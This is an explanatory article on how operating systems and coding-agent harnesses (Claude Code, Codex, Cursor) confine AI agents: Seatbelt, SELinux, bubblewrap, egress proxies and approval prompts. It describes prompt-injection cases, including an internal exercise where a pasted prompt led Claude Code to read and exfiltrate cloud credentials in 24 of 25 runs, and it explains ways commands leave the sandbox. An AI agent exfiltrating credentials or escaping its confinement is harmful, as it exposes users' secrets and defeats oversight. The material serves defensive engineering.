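Suppose Ana keeps the project in `~/Documents/project`. The first time the agent reads a file there, macOS asks whether Terminal may access Documents. She agrees because she wants the agent to work. The agent can then read the tax returns she also keeps in Documents, and so can every other command she runs from Terminal. Moving her SSH keys into Documents wouldn't protect them, because macOS treats both `ssh` and the agent as Terminal.

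Many developers go further and give Terminal Full Disk Access, a permission that covers all the protected folders at once. The Eclectic Light Company advises against leaving it on longer than necessary, because it applies to every command, including a malicious one somebody has tricked the user into pasting. But Full Disk Access doesn't override a Seatbelt profile, so commands under Ana's profile still couldn't read her keys.

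An agent with its own Mac app gets its own permissions, separate from the terminal's, but they can still be very broad. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and send messages on a Mac. Fortune (2026) reported that users have to grant ChatGPT Full Disk Access and permission to script and control other apps. OpenAI says that turning on the plugin doesn't by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. The app enforces that limit, while Full Disk Access allows access to much more than messages.

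### Other apps' data in macOS 27

From macOS 14, the system prompted the user when a program tried to read another app's container. If the user agreed and the program wasn't sandboxed, the program could read every sandboxed app's container until it quit. An agent looking around Ana's home directory could trigger this prompt, and she might well click "Allow" to get on with her work.

macOS 27, released in September 2026, no longer asks. Apple's beta release notes, quoted in *macOS 27 Golden Gate Announced* (2026), state that access to the containers of other developer teams is "denied by default" and that users can manage it in Privacy & Security settings. The final release notes have the same wording, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. The boundary is the developer's team, so two apps from one company can still share data.

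The change probably affects old programs as well as new ones, because Apple's notes for this entry don't limit it to apps built with the new developer tools, as they do for changes that apply only to those apps. For agents, the new default removes a decision that users often made in a hurry. But the agent gets only an error, so the harness may have to show Ana why the command failed.

Apple has also extended the protection to some apps that don't use the App Sandbox. A developer quoted in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* found that commands in Terminal could no longer open Firefox's profile folder but could still open the folder of MacPass, a password manager. He traced the difference to a list in `sandboxd` of selected apps. Such a list wouldn't cover `~/.ssh`, because that folder doesn't belong to an app.

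Apps can also no longer open the user's TCC database directly, which keeps a program with Full Disk Access from granting itself further permissions by editing the database. Full Disk Access itself may become less broad. In November 2026, The Eclectic Light Company reported that a beta of macOS 27.3 takes a new approach to the permission, and asked whether this gives users finer control.

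## Android and iOS: a separate policy for every app

Android and iOS apply a policy to every app from the moment the user installs it. Ana's laptop didn't distinguish her agent from her other programs until somebody wrote rules for it, and her Mac's privacy system treated it as part of Terminal. On a phone, an agent is an app, so the system already keeps it out of other apps' files.

Android gives each app its own Linux account and adds SELinux on top. iOS runs all third-party apps under one account and separates them with sandbox rules, code signatures and entitlements.

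### Android: an account for every app

Android uses Linux user accounts, which normally separate people sharing a computer, to separate apps. It assigns each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*. The app's private files belong to the same user ID.

Suppose Ana keeps her SSH keys in a login app on her phone and also installs a coding agent. If the agent tries to open a key, the kernel compares user IDs as it did on her laptop, but this time they differ, so it denies access.

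The kernel applies this check to any code an app runs, in any programming language. An agent app could start a shell, but the shell would have the app's user ID, so its commands could read the app's own files and little else.

Ana's registry rule is harder to enforce. An Android app needs the INTERNET permission to use the network, but that permission covers every server, so she would still need a proxy.

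Separate accounts also leave some problems of discretionary access control unsolved. An app owns its files and can make them readable to every other app by mistake. Smalley and Craig (2013), in *Security Enhanced (SE) Android*, give the example of Skype's Android app, which stored users' chat logs, home addresses and account balances in files that any other app could read and change. User IDs also don't restrict system services that run as root, so a flaw in one could give an attacker control of the phone.

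### Fitting SELinux to a phone

Smalley and Craig, who worked at the US National Security Agency, adapted SELinux to Android to close these gaps. Their policy puts system services and apps in separate domains. It also gives each app and its files a category, like the ones that keep containers apart on a server. The permission bits on Skype's files would still allow every app to access them, but SELinux would block other apps because they lack the right category.

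Android apps don't start the way ordinary Linux programs do:

1. The system server, which runs many of Android's central services, asks a process named zygote for a new app.
2. Zygote, which has already loaded the code that all apps share, makes a copy of itself.
3. The copy switches to the app's user ID.
4. It sets its SELinux label to the one the policy assigns to that app.
5. It loads the app's own code.

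The copy never executes a new program, so the usual domain transition doesn't happen. Smalley and Craig added step 4 to solve this. It has to come after step 3, because the app's domain may not have permission to change user IDs, and before the process creates any threads or files, which would otherwise get the wrong label.

They also added LSM hooks to Binder, the channel Android apps use to communicate with each other and with the system, so SELinux can control which processes may exchange messages.

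App developers and users don't have to write any rules. The policy could also be much smaller than the one for Fedora, a general-purpose Linux system:

| | SE Android | Fedora |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the compiled policy | 71 KB | 4,828 KB |
| Domains | 39 | 702 |
| Types | 182 | 3,197 |
| `allow` rules | 1,251 | 96,010 |
| Unconfined domains | 3 | 61 |

Fedora's policy has to suit many different servers and desktops, and administrators often adjust it. Android has a fixed set of system services, and most of its apps can use the same rules with different categories.

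### What the policy stopped

Smalley and Craig tested their policy against seven published exploits that gave an attacker root access through flaws in privileged services or the kernel. The policy blocked four of them: GingerBreak, Exploid, KillingInTheNameOf and mempodroid. The other three, Zimperlich, RageAgainstTheCage and psneuter, still produced a process running as root, but that process stayed in an unprivileged domain and couldn't use root's special powers.

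With GingerBreak, they went further and allowed each step that the policy had refused, to see how far an improved version of the exploit might get. The exploit eventually opened a root shell, but SELinux still denied that shell root's powers.

The initial policy was written before its developers had read about any of these exploits, so it wasn't tailored to pass the test. Mempodroid is a partial exception, because the initial policy only confined it. The policy blocked it completely after the developers added rules for the program it targeted. The exploits also dated from before Android had SELinux, so the people who wrote them had no reason to look for a way around it.

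The policy would also have protected the files that Skype, Lookout Mobile Security and Opera Mobile had left open to everyone. In 200 runs of a benchmark, the phone's average score was 4,165 with SELinux and 4,173 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The database test slowed by about 4%.

Smalley and Craig write that, besides kernel flaws, SELinux can't address threats from other phone components with direct access to memory, such as the processor that handles the radio.

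Android adopted the design in stages. Version 4.3, released in July 2013, only logged violations, and version 4.4 began enforcing the policy that October, according to a timeline by Smalley (2014). Separate categories for each app came later. In Android 5, all third-party apps shared one SELinux context and were kept apart mainly by their user IDs. Since Android 9, ordinary apps built for that version or later each have their own SELinux sandbox, which also stops them from making their files readable by all other apps, as Skype had done.

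Android 8 added a seccomp filter for all apps. Android 10 limited their direct access to the file system, so an app can no longer browse the folder of camera photos directly. The Android Open Source Project tells developers to share files through a content provider, a part of the app that gives other apps access to chosen items.

### Isolated processes

An Android app can move risky work into an isolated process, which has far fewer rights than the app itself. The developer sets `android:isolatedProcess="true"` on a service in the app's manifest, the file that lists the app's components. Android then gives the process a user ID between 99000 and 99999 and puts it in a strict SELinux domain named `isolated_app`.

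Chrome runs its renderers, which handle untrusted web pages, in isolated processes. According to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, the main browser process stays in `untrusted_app`, the usual domain for user-installed apps.

The Android Open Source Project's policy contains this rule for isolated processes:

`allow isolated_app app_data_file:file { append read write getattr lock };`

The list doesn't include `open`, so the process can read and write a file that the app has opened and passed to it, but can't open an app's files itself. A `neverallow` rule also forbids it to create any sockets except Unix domain sockets, so it has no network connection of its own. The policy compiler rejects any policy that grants access forbidden by a `neverallow` rule, which prevents a phone maker that adds its own rules from removing the restriction by accident.

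Android also has a service for inference (running a trained model to get an answer), which the system runs as an isolated process, according to AOSP Books' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, an unofficial guide that quotes Android's source code. A related domain, `isolated_compute_app`, is for isolated work that needs more computing resources. It can find some extra services, including those for the camera and audio, but the Android Open Source Project describes it as restricting outgoing data to protect privacy. In a copy of the policy published by Unplugged, the ban on network sockets covers this domain too.

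These limits suit a language model because it processes private text with complex software. If a malicious input took over the inference process, the attacker would need another way to send the text out.

Google's *Gemini Nano* describes similar limits for its own on-device model. The model runs in a system service named AICore, which has no direct internet access and downloads new models through a separate open-source app. AICore is isolated from most other packages, and Google says the service keeps no record of requests or answers. Developers can build agents on the model with a component that runs the loop of model answers and tool calls. The isolation covers the model's computation, but a tool that an app supplies still has the app's rights.

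### iOS: one account and many sandboxes

Every third-party app on an iPhone runs as the same unprivileged user, `mobile`, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. Because the apps share a user ID, iOS can't use it to keep one app out of another's files and must rely on the sandbox instead.

iOS gives each app a container, a home directory placed at a random location during installation, and the sandbox limits the app to it. As on the Mac, hooks in the kernel pass requests to separate policy modules. IAIK's *iOS Application Security* (2024), a university lecture, lists code signing among the features built on this mechanism. Ana's agent has to go through a system service to get a photo or a contact. Access to user information also depends on the entitlements in the app's signature, which the app can't change.

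iOS also controls which code may run at all. It doesn't let users install unsigned apps from websites, and outside the European Union every app has to come from the App Store, as Apple explains in its platform security guide. iOS checks code signatures again while an app is running.

This is a serious obstacle for a coding agent, which constantly produces new code. A program that compiles code in memory has to write the instructions there and then execute them. iOS normally doesn't allow memory to be both writable and executable. The exception requires an entitlement that Apple reserves for itself, and Safari uses it to compile JavaScript. Even with the entitlement, a program can request such memory only once.

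A third-party app also can't start other programs the way a shell does. The sandbox blocks most system calls, as IAIK notes, and Apple leaves tools it considers unnecessary out of iOS. Ana's harness therefore couldn't run `git` or a compiler as a separate program. Its developer could build similar functions into the app, or include an interpreter that reads scripts as data. A script the model writes would then run with the app's rights, inside its container.

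Ana's file rules hold on both Android and iOS if the project is in the agent's own directory and the keys belong to another app. But both systems only separate apps from each other. If the harness keeps her credentials for the model provider in the same app as the model's scripts, neither system automatically protects the credentials from those scripts. On Android, the developer could move the scripts into an isolated process.

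### The same controls on Apple's servers

Some requests need a larger model than a phone can run. Apple sends these to Private Cloud Compute, a service that it introduced in 2024. Its servers originally all used Apple's own chips, and they run a hardened operating system built from parts of iOS and macOS. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes several controls that also exist on an iPhone:

- A server runs only code on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nothing can change the list while the server is running, so an attacker can't compile or inject new code.
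- Sandboxing limits how far an attacker who took over one process could get.
- The first steps of processing a request happen in a separate address space, away from other parts of the system.

Apple removed remote shells and debugging tools, which its own staff could otherwise have used to read requests. The servers have no general-purpose log and can send out only specific, pre-approved measurements. They delete a user's data after answering and discard the encryption keys for their storage at every restart.

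A user's device sends data only to servers that prove they are running software from a public list. Apple publishes that software so researchers can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs code with arbitrary entitlements.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged Apple's design far better than many existing ones, but pointed out that Apple's promise to use personal data only for the user's request, and not to keep it, can't hold for every use of machine learning. The promise may hold if the service only runs inference.

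In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA chips to run its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a similar separation on this hardware. A dedicated process in its own namespace parses the first network data of each request. The servers replace the shared inference software after a short time, and a separate virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the keys. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview that summer.

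All of this protects Ana's data while the model processes it, but it doesn't make the model's answer safe to act on. If an invitation in her calendar contains a prompt injection, a perfectly confined model can still answer with a request to delete her photos.

### Acting through other apps

On her laptop, Ana's agent does most of its work through shell commands. On a phone, it has to ask other apps to act for it. Android 16 introduced a system for this named AppFunctions, in which an app offers functions with defined inputs and outputs, such as one that saves a note. AOSP Books describes how a call works:

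1. The agent sends the system server the name of the function and its inputs.
2. The system server checks that the agent has permission to call functions and is on a list of approved agents. It also checks that the user or the system has given the agent access to the other app.
3. It connects to the other app and passes on the request, along with the agent's identity.
4. The other app runs the function with its own rights and returns the result.

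The agent never opens the file that contains the note. Android also records which agent called which app, and when, in an access history.

Android stores access permissions for each pair of agent and app, so Ana could let her agent use her notes app but not her banking app. If the notes app offers one function to read notes and another to delete them, the same grant appears to cover both. The notes app can turn off its delete function or refuse a particular call.

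SELinux can't easily make that distinction. Smalley and Craig noted that when apps share data through Android's services, the kernel handles only messages between each app and the system server. A rule about those messages can't distinguish a request to save a note from one to delete it, so the services and apps have to check which requests to allow.

Android also has a system called Computer Control, which gives an agent a virtual display where it can tap, swipe and take screenshots. This works even if an app doesn't offer any functions. But limits on individual functions don't help if the agent can press the app's delete button instead.

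On Apple's systems, apps offer actions through the App Intents framework. When an action follows one of Apple's standard descriptions, called schemas, Siri's model can use it as a tool. Developers can also build separate agents with Apple's Foundation Models framework.

### Apple's advice to developers

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a session from its June developer conference, explains how to protect such agents against prompt injection. Its example is an imaginary social network for tea drinkers, with an agent that organises tea parties. The agent reads the user's calendar and friends' posts, and it can order tea, post messages, set timers and delete photos.

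Apple tells developers to start by listing everything the model reads that an outsider could have written. Here that means the calendar, because anyone can send an invitation, and the friends' posts. Developers then work out what harm each action could do. Ordering tea can cost money, a public post can leak private data, and deleting a photo may be irreversible.

Even a timer can be a risk because it can have a text label. A prompt injection could make the model write instructions into the label, and the model would read them later when the user asks for a list of timers.

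Apple recommends starting with deterministic protections, which work the same way every time and are easier to check. In the Foundation Models framework, a developer can add an `onToolCall` function that runs before every tool call. If the function returns an error, the tool doesn't run. In Apple's example, the function asks the user to confirm each order of tea.

Another function, `historyTransform`, changes the text before the model reads it. It can remove sensitive data so that the model can't leak it. It can also put markers around untrusted text, a technique called spotlighting. Apple treats spotlighting as an additional measure because an attacker may be able to write text that defeats it. The changes last for only one run of the model, so the app has to reapply them each time.

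These functions are part of the app, so they protect the user only if the developer writes them correctly. For actions that Siri calls through App Intents, the system makes some of the decisions itself. It considers the action's risk and the current situation, and asks the user to confirm if the overall risk is high. Apple gives no figures on how often these confirmations stop an attack.

Siri also works on a locked phone, so somebody who picks up Ana's phone could try to use her apps through Siri. Apple advises developers to require an unlocked phone for risky actions. Each schema has a default rule for this, which a developer can make stricter. If the developer tries to weaken it, the app won't build.

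## Claude Code, Codex and Cursor: confining the commands an agent runs

Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor all run shell commands on the developer's computer, under the developer's own account. All three can sandbox those commands, using Seatbelt on the Mac. On Linux, Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, while Claude Code and Codex now use a tool called bubblewrap. By default, none of the three stops a command from reading `~/.ssh`. Ana could enforce all three of her rules with Claude Code or Codex, but she would have to change the settings.

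### From `npm test` to the sandbox

Suppose Ana's project is written in JavaScript and she asks the agent to fix a failing test. The model chooses the command `npm test`, which runs whatever test command the project's `package.json` file contains. The command then goes through these steps:

1. The model returns a request to run `npm test` in a shell.
2. The harness compares the text of the command with its permission rules and decides whether to ask Ana first.
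3. It turns its sandbox settings into a policy for this command.
4. It starts a launcher, which sets up the sandbox and starts a shell inside it.
5. The shell starts `npm`, which starts the test program. Each process inherits the sandbox.
6. The harness collects the output and passes it to the model.

In step 2, the harness can judge a command only by its text. If the agent has already rewritten `package.json`, `npm test` could do almost anything. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* points out that the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process, so the limits hold even if a command does more than its name suggests.

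On a Mac, `sandbox-exec` launches the agent's commands. Codex gives it a Seatbelt profile that matches the mode the user selected, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Cursor writes a profile at run time from the workspace and administrator settings and the user's list of ignored files.

### How bubblewrap works

bubblewrap gives a process its own restricted view of files, processes and the network. It does this with namespaces, which are groups of processes that have their own version of some system resource:

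- A mount namespace has its own record of which files and directories appear at which paths.
- A PID namespace has its own list of processes, so a program inside can't find or stop Ana's editor.
- A network namespace has its own network connections. A new one has no link to the outside.
- A user namespace lets an ordinary user create the other three without root.

Here is a simplified version of the command that Codex would run for Ana, based on OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the guide that accompanies the source code:

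```
bwrap --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      --ro-bind / / \
      --dev /dev --proc /proc \
      --bind    /home/ana/project      /home/ana/project \
      --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
      sh -c "npm test"
```

The first line creates the namespaces, and `bwrap` always adds a mount namespace. The second makes the whole disk available read-only at its usual place. The third supplies basic devices and a list of only the sandbox's processes. Then `--bind` puts a writable view of the project over the read-only one, and the last `--ro-bind` makes the project's `.git` directory read-only again. The order matters because each view covers the ones before it.

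If the test program tries to write to Ana's shell configuration, the kernel blocks the write because the file is on a read-only mount. Before starting the command, Codex also sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter that limits network calls.

Codex protects its own settings in `~/project/.codex` in the same way. If that directory doesn't exist, Codex can't make it read-only, and the agent could create it. OpenAI closed this gap in March 2026 by having Codex mount `/dev/null`, an empty device, at the missing path.

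In November 2025, Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's developers wanted a more uniform way to isolate files, so they made bubblewrap the default in version 0.115, and Landlock is now a fallback. bubblewrap also allows nested exceptions, so Codex can make a project writable, hide one directory in it, and make a subdirectory of the hidden one writable again. Ana can therefore hide the `.env` file in her project, which was impractical with Landlock's rules.

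The mounts are fixed when the sandbox starts, though. If Ana wants to hide every file whose name ends in `.env`, Codex on Linux has to search for matching files before then, and a setting limits how deep it searches. Seatbelt checks the pattern when a program opens a file, so on a Mac the rule also covers files created after the command started.

### Letting some traffic out

A network namespace works for many test suites, because a test can start a server inside the sandbox and connect to it. The test can't reach the internet or a database that Ana runs outside the sandbox.

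`npm install` does need the registry. Both Claude Code and Codex can provide access through an egress proxy, a program outside the sandbox through which all of the sandbox's network traffic must pass. In Codex on Linux, a request takes this route:

1. `npm` reads the proxy's address from an environment variable and connects to it inside the network namespace.
2. A bridge at that address passes the data through a Unix domain socket to the other half of the bridge, outside the sandbox.
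3. The outer half connects to the proxy.
4. The proxy checks the host name against its list and either connects to the registry or refuses.

The Unix domain socket works across the boundary because programs find it by its path in the file system. The bridge gives package installers the ordinary network address they expect. A program that ignores the environment variable gets no connection. If Codex can't find a valid route to the proxy, it blocks the connection rather than allowing a direct one.

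Once the bridge is running, a seccomp filter stops the command from creating Unix domain sockets, so it can't connect to `ssh-agent`. Claude Code uses a similar arrangement with a relay program named `socat`, but on Linux the filter that blocks these sockets is an optional extra, so Ana should check that she has it.

Codex blocks network access by default. Its older settings have one switch for network access and another for the proxy. If Ana turns on only the first, her commands can contact any server.

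Hostile code may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts, because Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. For users who need a stronger guarantee, Anthropic suggests a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. An allowed host can also receive data it shouldn't, as happened with Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork.

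### The three products compared

The table shows the products' default behaviour in late 2026, except for the Cursor column, which is based on version 2.0 and Haugland's account from February 2026. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A hook is a command the harness runs automatically at a certain point, such as after each edit.

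| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback | Landlock and seccomp |
| How it is turned on | By the user or an administrator | Automatically | By the "Run in Sandbox" setting |
| Reads | Almost the whole computer | The whole file system | The whole file system except ignored files |
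| Writes | Working directory | Workspace and temporary directories | Workspace and `/tmp` |
| Network | Asks about each new host | Off | Off |
| Protected files in the workspace | Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.codex`, `.agents` | Editor settings, `.cursorignore`, Git's hooks and configuration, most of `.cursor` |
| What the sandbox leaves out | Built-in file tools, MCP servers, hooks, screen control | MCP servers, app connectors, browser and screen control | It applies to terminal commands |
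| If it can't start | Warns, then runs commands without a sandbox | Warns about problems with bubblewrap, may use a fallback, and refuses policies it can't enforce | Uses a list of approved commands if the model doesn't support sandboxing |
| Who can lift it | The user, unless an administrator forbids it | The user, or a reviewer agent if the user chooses one | The user |

Each product handles writes to `.git` differently. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so a commit needs permission to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of `.git` that could make Git run other programs, so the agent can commit. Cursor has a separate setting for Git writes.

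If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs without it. This resembles the best-effort approach that Salaün recommends for Landlock and has the same drawback, because Ana may miss the warning. Anthropic's `failIfUnavailable` setting stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex refuses to run a command on a Mac if Seatbelt can't enforce the selected policy.

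### Ana's rules in two settings files

In Claude Code, Ana can put the following in her project's `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["Read(~/.ssh/**)"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": { "denyRead": ["~/"], "allowRead": ["."] },
    "network": { "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"] }
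  }
}
```

`denyRead` stops commands from reading anything in her home directory, and `allowRead` makes an exception for the project. The same two lines would not work in her personal settings file, where the dot means `~/.claude` instead of the project.

The `Read` rule at the top is necessary because Claude Code can also open a file with a built-in tool that runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code applies `Read` rules to that tool and adds them to the sandbox's policy, so this one rule covers both. For the built-in tool, however, the harness checks the rule.

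Codex puts the same rules in a permission profile:

```toml
default_permissions = "ana"

[permissions.ana.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"          # system files that common tools need

[permissions.ana.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
".env" = "deny"

[permissions.ana.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.ana.network.domains]
"registry.npmjs.org" = "allow"
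```

This is an allow-list, so it doesn't need to mention `~/.ssh`. Ana has to protect `.codex` herself because a profile written from scratch doesn't inherit the built-in one's protections. In July 2026, OpenAI still described permission profiles as a beta feature.

Neither file is enough for every project. `npm` stores downloaded packages in Ana's home directory, and many developers also install Node.js, the program that runs their JavaScript, there, so she would have to allow those paths. If her tests use Jest, a test runner, they may hang in Claude Code's sandbox because Jest can use a file-watching service that doesn't work there. Anthropic recommends running `jest --no-watchman` instead.

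### Cursor's choices

Cursor considered four ways to confine commands on a Mac. The App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Haugland adds that, once signed, a program the agent had written or modified could inherit the trust that macOS places in Cursor. Containers could run only Linux programs, so they were unsuitable for building Mac apps. Virtual machines took too long to start and used too much memory. Cursor therefore chose Seatbelt, although Apple advises against using it.

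Linux was harder because of `.cursorignore`, where developers list the files the agent should not see. A Seatbelt profile can include the list as patterns, but neither seccomp nor Landlock can express it. Cursor's Linux sandbox therefore shows the agent the workspace through an overlay file system and covers each ignored file with a copy that Landlock stops the agent from reading or changing. Finding and covering these files is the slowest part of starting the Linux sandbox.

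Cursor also had to change what it told the model, because agents in early tests kept retrying a blocked command without asking for more access. It began naming the restriction that caused each failure and sometimes suggesting that the agent ask for permission. Haugland says agents then recovered much better and scored higher on Cursor's internal benchmark, but gives no figures.

### Approval prompts and how people answer them

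The companies built these sandboxes partly because people who see too many approval prompts stop reading them carefully, a problem the companies call approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. Most commands a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The rate at which they approved harmful commands would be more informative, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Anthropic also reports that experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users and interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the agent's overall direction instead of checking each step. Anthropic doubts this will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

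A sandbox lets the harness run more commands without the user's approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Cursor reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox.

Both companies are describing their own products, and neither account includes the underlying data. The two reductions aren't comparable, because one counts prompts and the other counts stops. Both measure convenience and don't show how much harm the sandboxes prevented, since a sandbox with very loose rules would also reduce prompts.

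### A harmful prompt that a user pasted

Anthropic's best evidence for hard limits comes from an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step told the agent to read `~/.aws/credentials`, a file of cloud passwords, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and the agent sent the passwords in 24 of those runs.

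This result comes from one prompt written to deceive, so it is weak evidence of how often agents leak data in normal use. But it shows why checks on the model can fail in such cases. Those checks look for actions the user didn't ask for, and because the user had pasted the instructions, reading and sending the file looked like part of the task. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

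Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack. A file limit can keep the agent from opening the credentials file, and a network limit can keep it from sending what it has read to the attacker's server, without either having to determine what the user meant.

With Claude Code's default sandbox settings, the outcome would still depend on the employee. The sandbox would let the agent read the file, then ask the employee whether to allow a connection to a new host. An employee who had just pasted a prompt that involved contacting that host might well agree. A rule against reading `~/.aws` would have kept the passwords from the agent without requiring a decision from the employee.

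### Broad reading by default

All three products restrict writing much more tightly than reading, which helps existing tools work because compilers and package managers read files all over the disk. Ana's keys therefore depend on the network limit for protection. When Anthropic announced its sandbox in 2025, it said that a compromised Claude Code could not steal a user's SSH keys. But the agent can read them by default, so the claim is true only if the network limit holds.

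The network limit doesn't cover the harness's own connection to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. When a command prints a file, the harness sends the output over that connection. Anthropic states that isolation doesn't change what Claude Code sends to the model. If the agent runs `cat` on one of Ana's keys, a copy leaves her laptop even if every other connection is blocked.

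Anthropic warns in its documentation that the default includes `~/.ssh` and tells users to block it. OpenAI recommends `deny` rules for such directories. In both cases, Ana has to know about the problem and block the directories herself.

Credentials can also reach a command through environment variables, which a process normally inherits from its parent. File rules don't affect these variables. Claude Code has a separate setting that removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of the commands it starts.

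### Tools outside the sandbox

An MCP server that Ana installs runs with her full rights, outside the sandbox around shell commands. If the server offers a tool that reads files, the agent can use it to read a file that the sandbox stops `cat` from opening.

Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program, confines the whole of Claude Code, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. But the harness still needs its own files and network access, so Ana would have to allow writes to `~/.claude` and connections to Anthropic's servers, and the agent's commands would get the same access. She had the same problem with SELinux when the harness and its commands shared a domain.

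The runtime blocks changes to Git hooks and several other dangerous files at the top of the project. On Linux, it builds most of its list of protected files when the session starts, so it doesn't protect the hooks of a repository that the agent clones later. Anthropic advises users to review any files a session creates before relying on them.

### Settings that come with a project

A project can contain settings for the agent, including hooks. This lets a team share its configuration, but a stranger's repository can also contain commands for the harness to run.

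Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material in a folder before asking the user whether to trust it. In the simplest case, a developer who opened somebody else's repository to review it could cause Claude Code to run a hook from the repository's settings. A sandbox around the model's commands doesn't confine the hook, because the harness runs it directly. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration.

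Codex has had to deal with the same issue. Version 0.169.0, released on 13 November 2026, keeps a project's configuration and MCP servers off in untrusted directories when Codex runs through `codex exec`, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A user who trusts the project can add `--trust`.

An agent can also write settings that take effect the next time somebody starts the harness, so all three products protect their own configuration files.

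### Permission to leave the sandbox

Some commands can't work inside the sandbox. In Claude Code, when the sandbox makes a command fail, the model may retry it with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` option. The harness then normally asks the user for approval, although an existing permission rule can approve the command instead. Codex and Cursor can also ask to run a command outside their sandboxes.

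This brings back approval fatigue where a mistake does the most harm. Users see fewer prompts than before, but approving any one of them can remove a command's restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can let a command run outside the sandbox. Ana's settings file turns this option off with `allowUnsandboxedCommands`.

Codex users can send these requests to a reviewer agent instead. The reviewer checks for data theft, attempts to find credentials, lasting damage to security and destructive actions. If the review hits an error or times out, the action doesn't run. The reviewer doesn't get tired as a person would, but it is another language model and can misjudge a request.

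Users can also exempt particular commands permanently. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running every `docker` command outside it. This is a large exception, because Docker can start a container with access to the host's files. A company's administrator can require the sandbox and forbid retries outside it, but can't stop developers from exempting commands themselves. OpenAI lets administrators limit which permission profiles developers may choose.

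### Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces

bubblewrap needs a user namespace, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict who can create one. Because user namespaces expose more of the kernel to ordinary programs, Ubuntu uses AppArmor to allow them only for selected ones. A measure that protects the kernel from untrusted programs can therefore stop Ana from sandboxing one.

On Ubuntu 24.04, she can fix this by loading an AppArmor profile for `bwrap`, which requires root access once. Ubuntu 25.04 already includes a suitable profile, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*.

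The profile caused trouble when Codex 0.115 began using a bundled copy of bubblewrap. AppArmor identifies programs by their paths, so on affected machines `/usr/bin/bwrap` worked but an identical program somewhere else did not. OpenAI changed Codex to prefer the system's copy. Codex ignores any `bwrap` in the current directory, which an agent could have put there.

If the profile doesn't help, Ana can turn off Ubuntu's restriction for the whole machine with a command from OpenAI's instructions. Her agent would then get its sandbox, but every other program on her laptop could create user namespaces too. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for machines that don't allow user namespaces, and Anthropic recommends it only when something else, such as a container, already isolates the agent.

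## Separate user accounts for agents, and the gap between user and program

An agent with its own user account can have different permissions from the person it works for. OpenAI gave Codex separate accounts on Windows after finding that the Windows firewall couldn't target the agent's commands separately when they ran under the developer's account. Microsoft is building agent accounts into Windows. On Linux or a Mac, Ana can create an agent account with decades-old tools.

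### Three ways to identify the agent

Permission bits can't distinguish Ana's editor from her agent, because both run under her account. A rule for a named program can, but the program's name reveals little about what the agent is doing. If she runs the agent on `~/project` and on `~/client`, both runs use the same program file, so a rule for that file has to allow both directories. When the agent starts a build script, the program that runs is often an interpreter such as Python, so a rule for the interpreter would also apply to Ana's own scripts.

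The table compares Ana's editor, her agent and a Python build script that the agent starts. Each tries to read a key in `~/.ssh` and write a file in `~/project`. Under "By account", Ana relies only on ordinary permission bits. Under "By program", one rule lets the agent's program file use the project but not the keys. Under "By process tree", the same limits apply to the agent's process and everything it starts.

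| | By account | By program | By process tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Reads keys, writes project | Reads keys, writes project | Reads keys, writes project |
| Agent | Reads keys, writes project | Writes project only | Writes project only |
| Build script | Reads keys, writes project | Reads keys, writes project | Writes project only |

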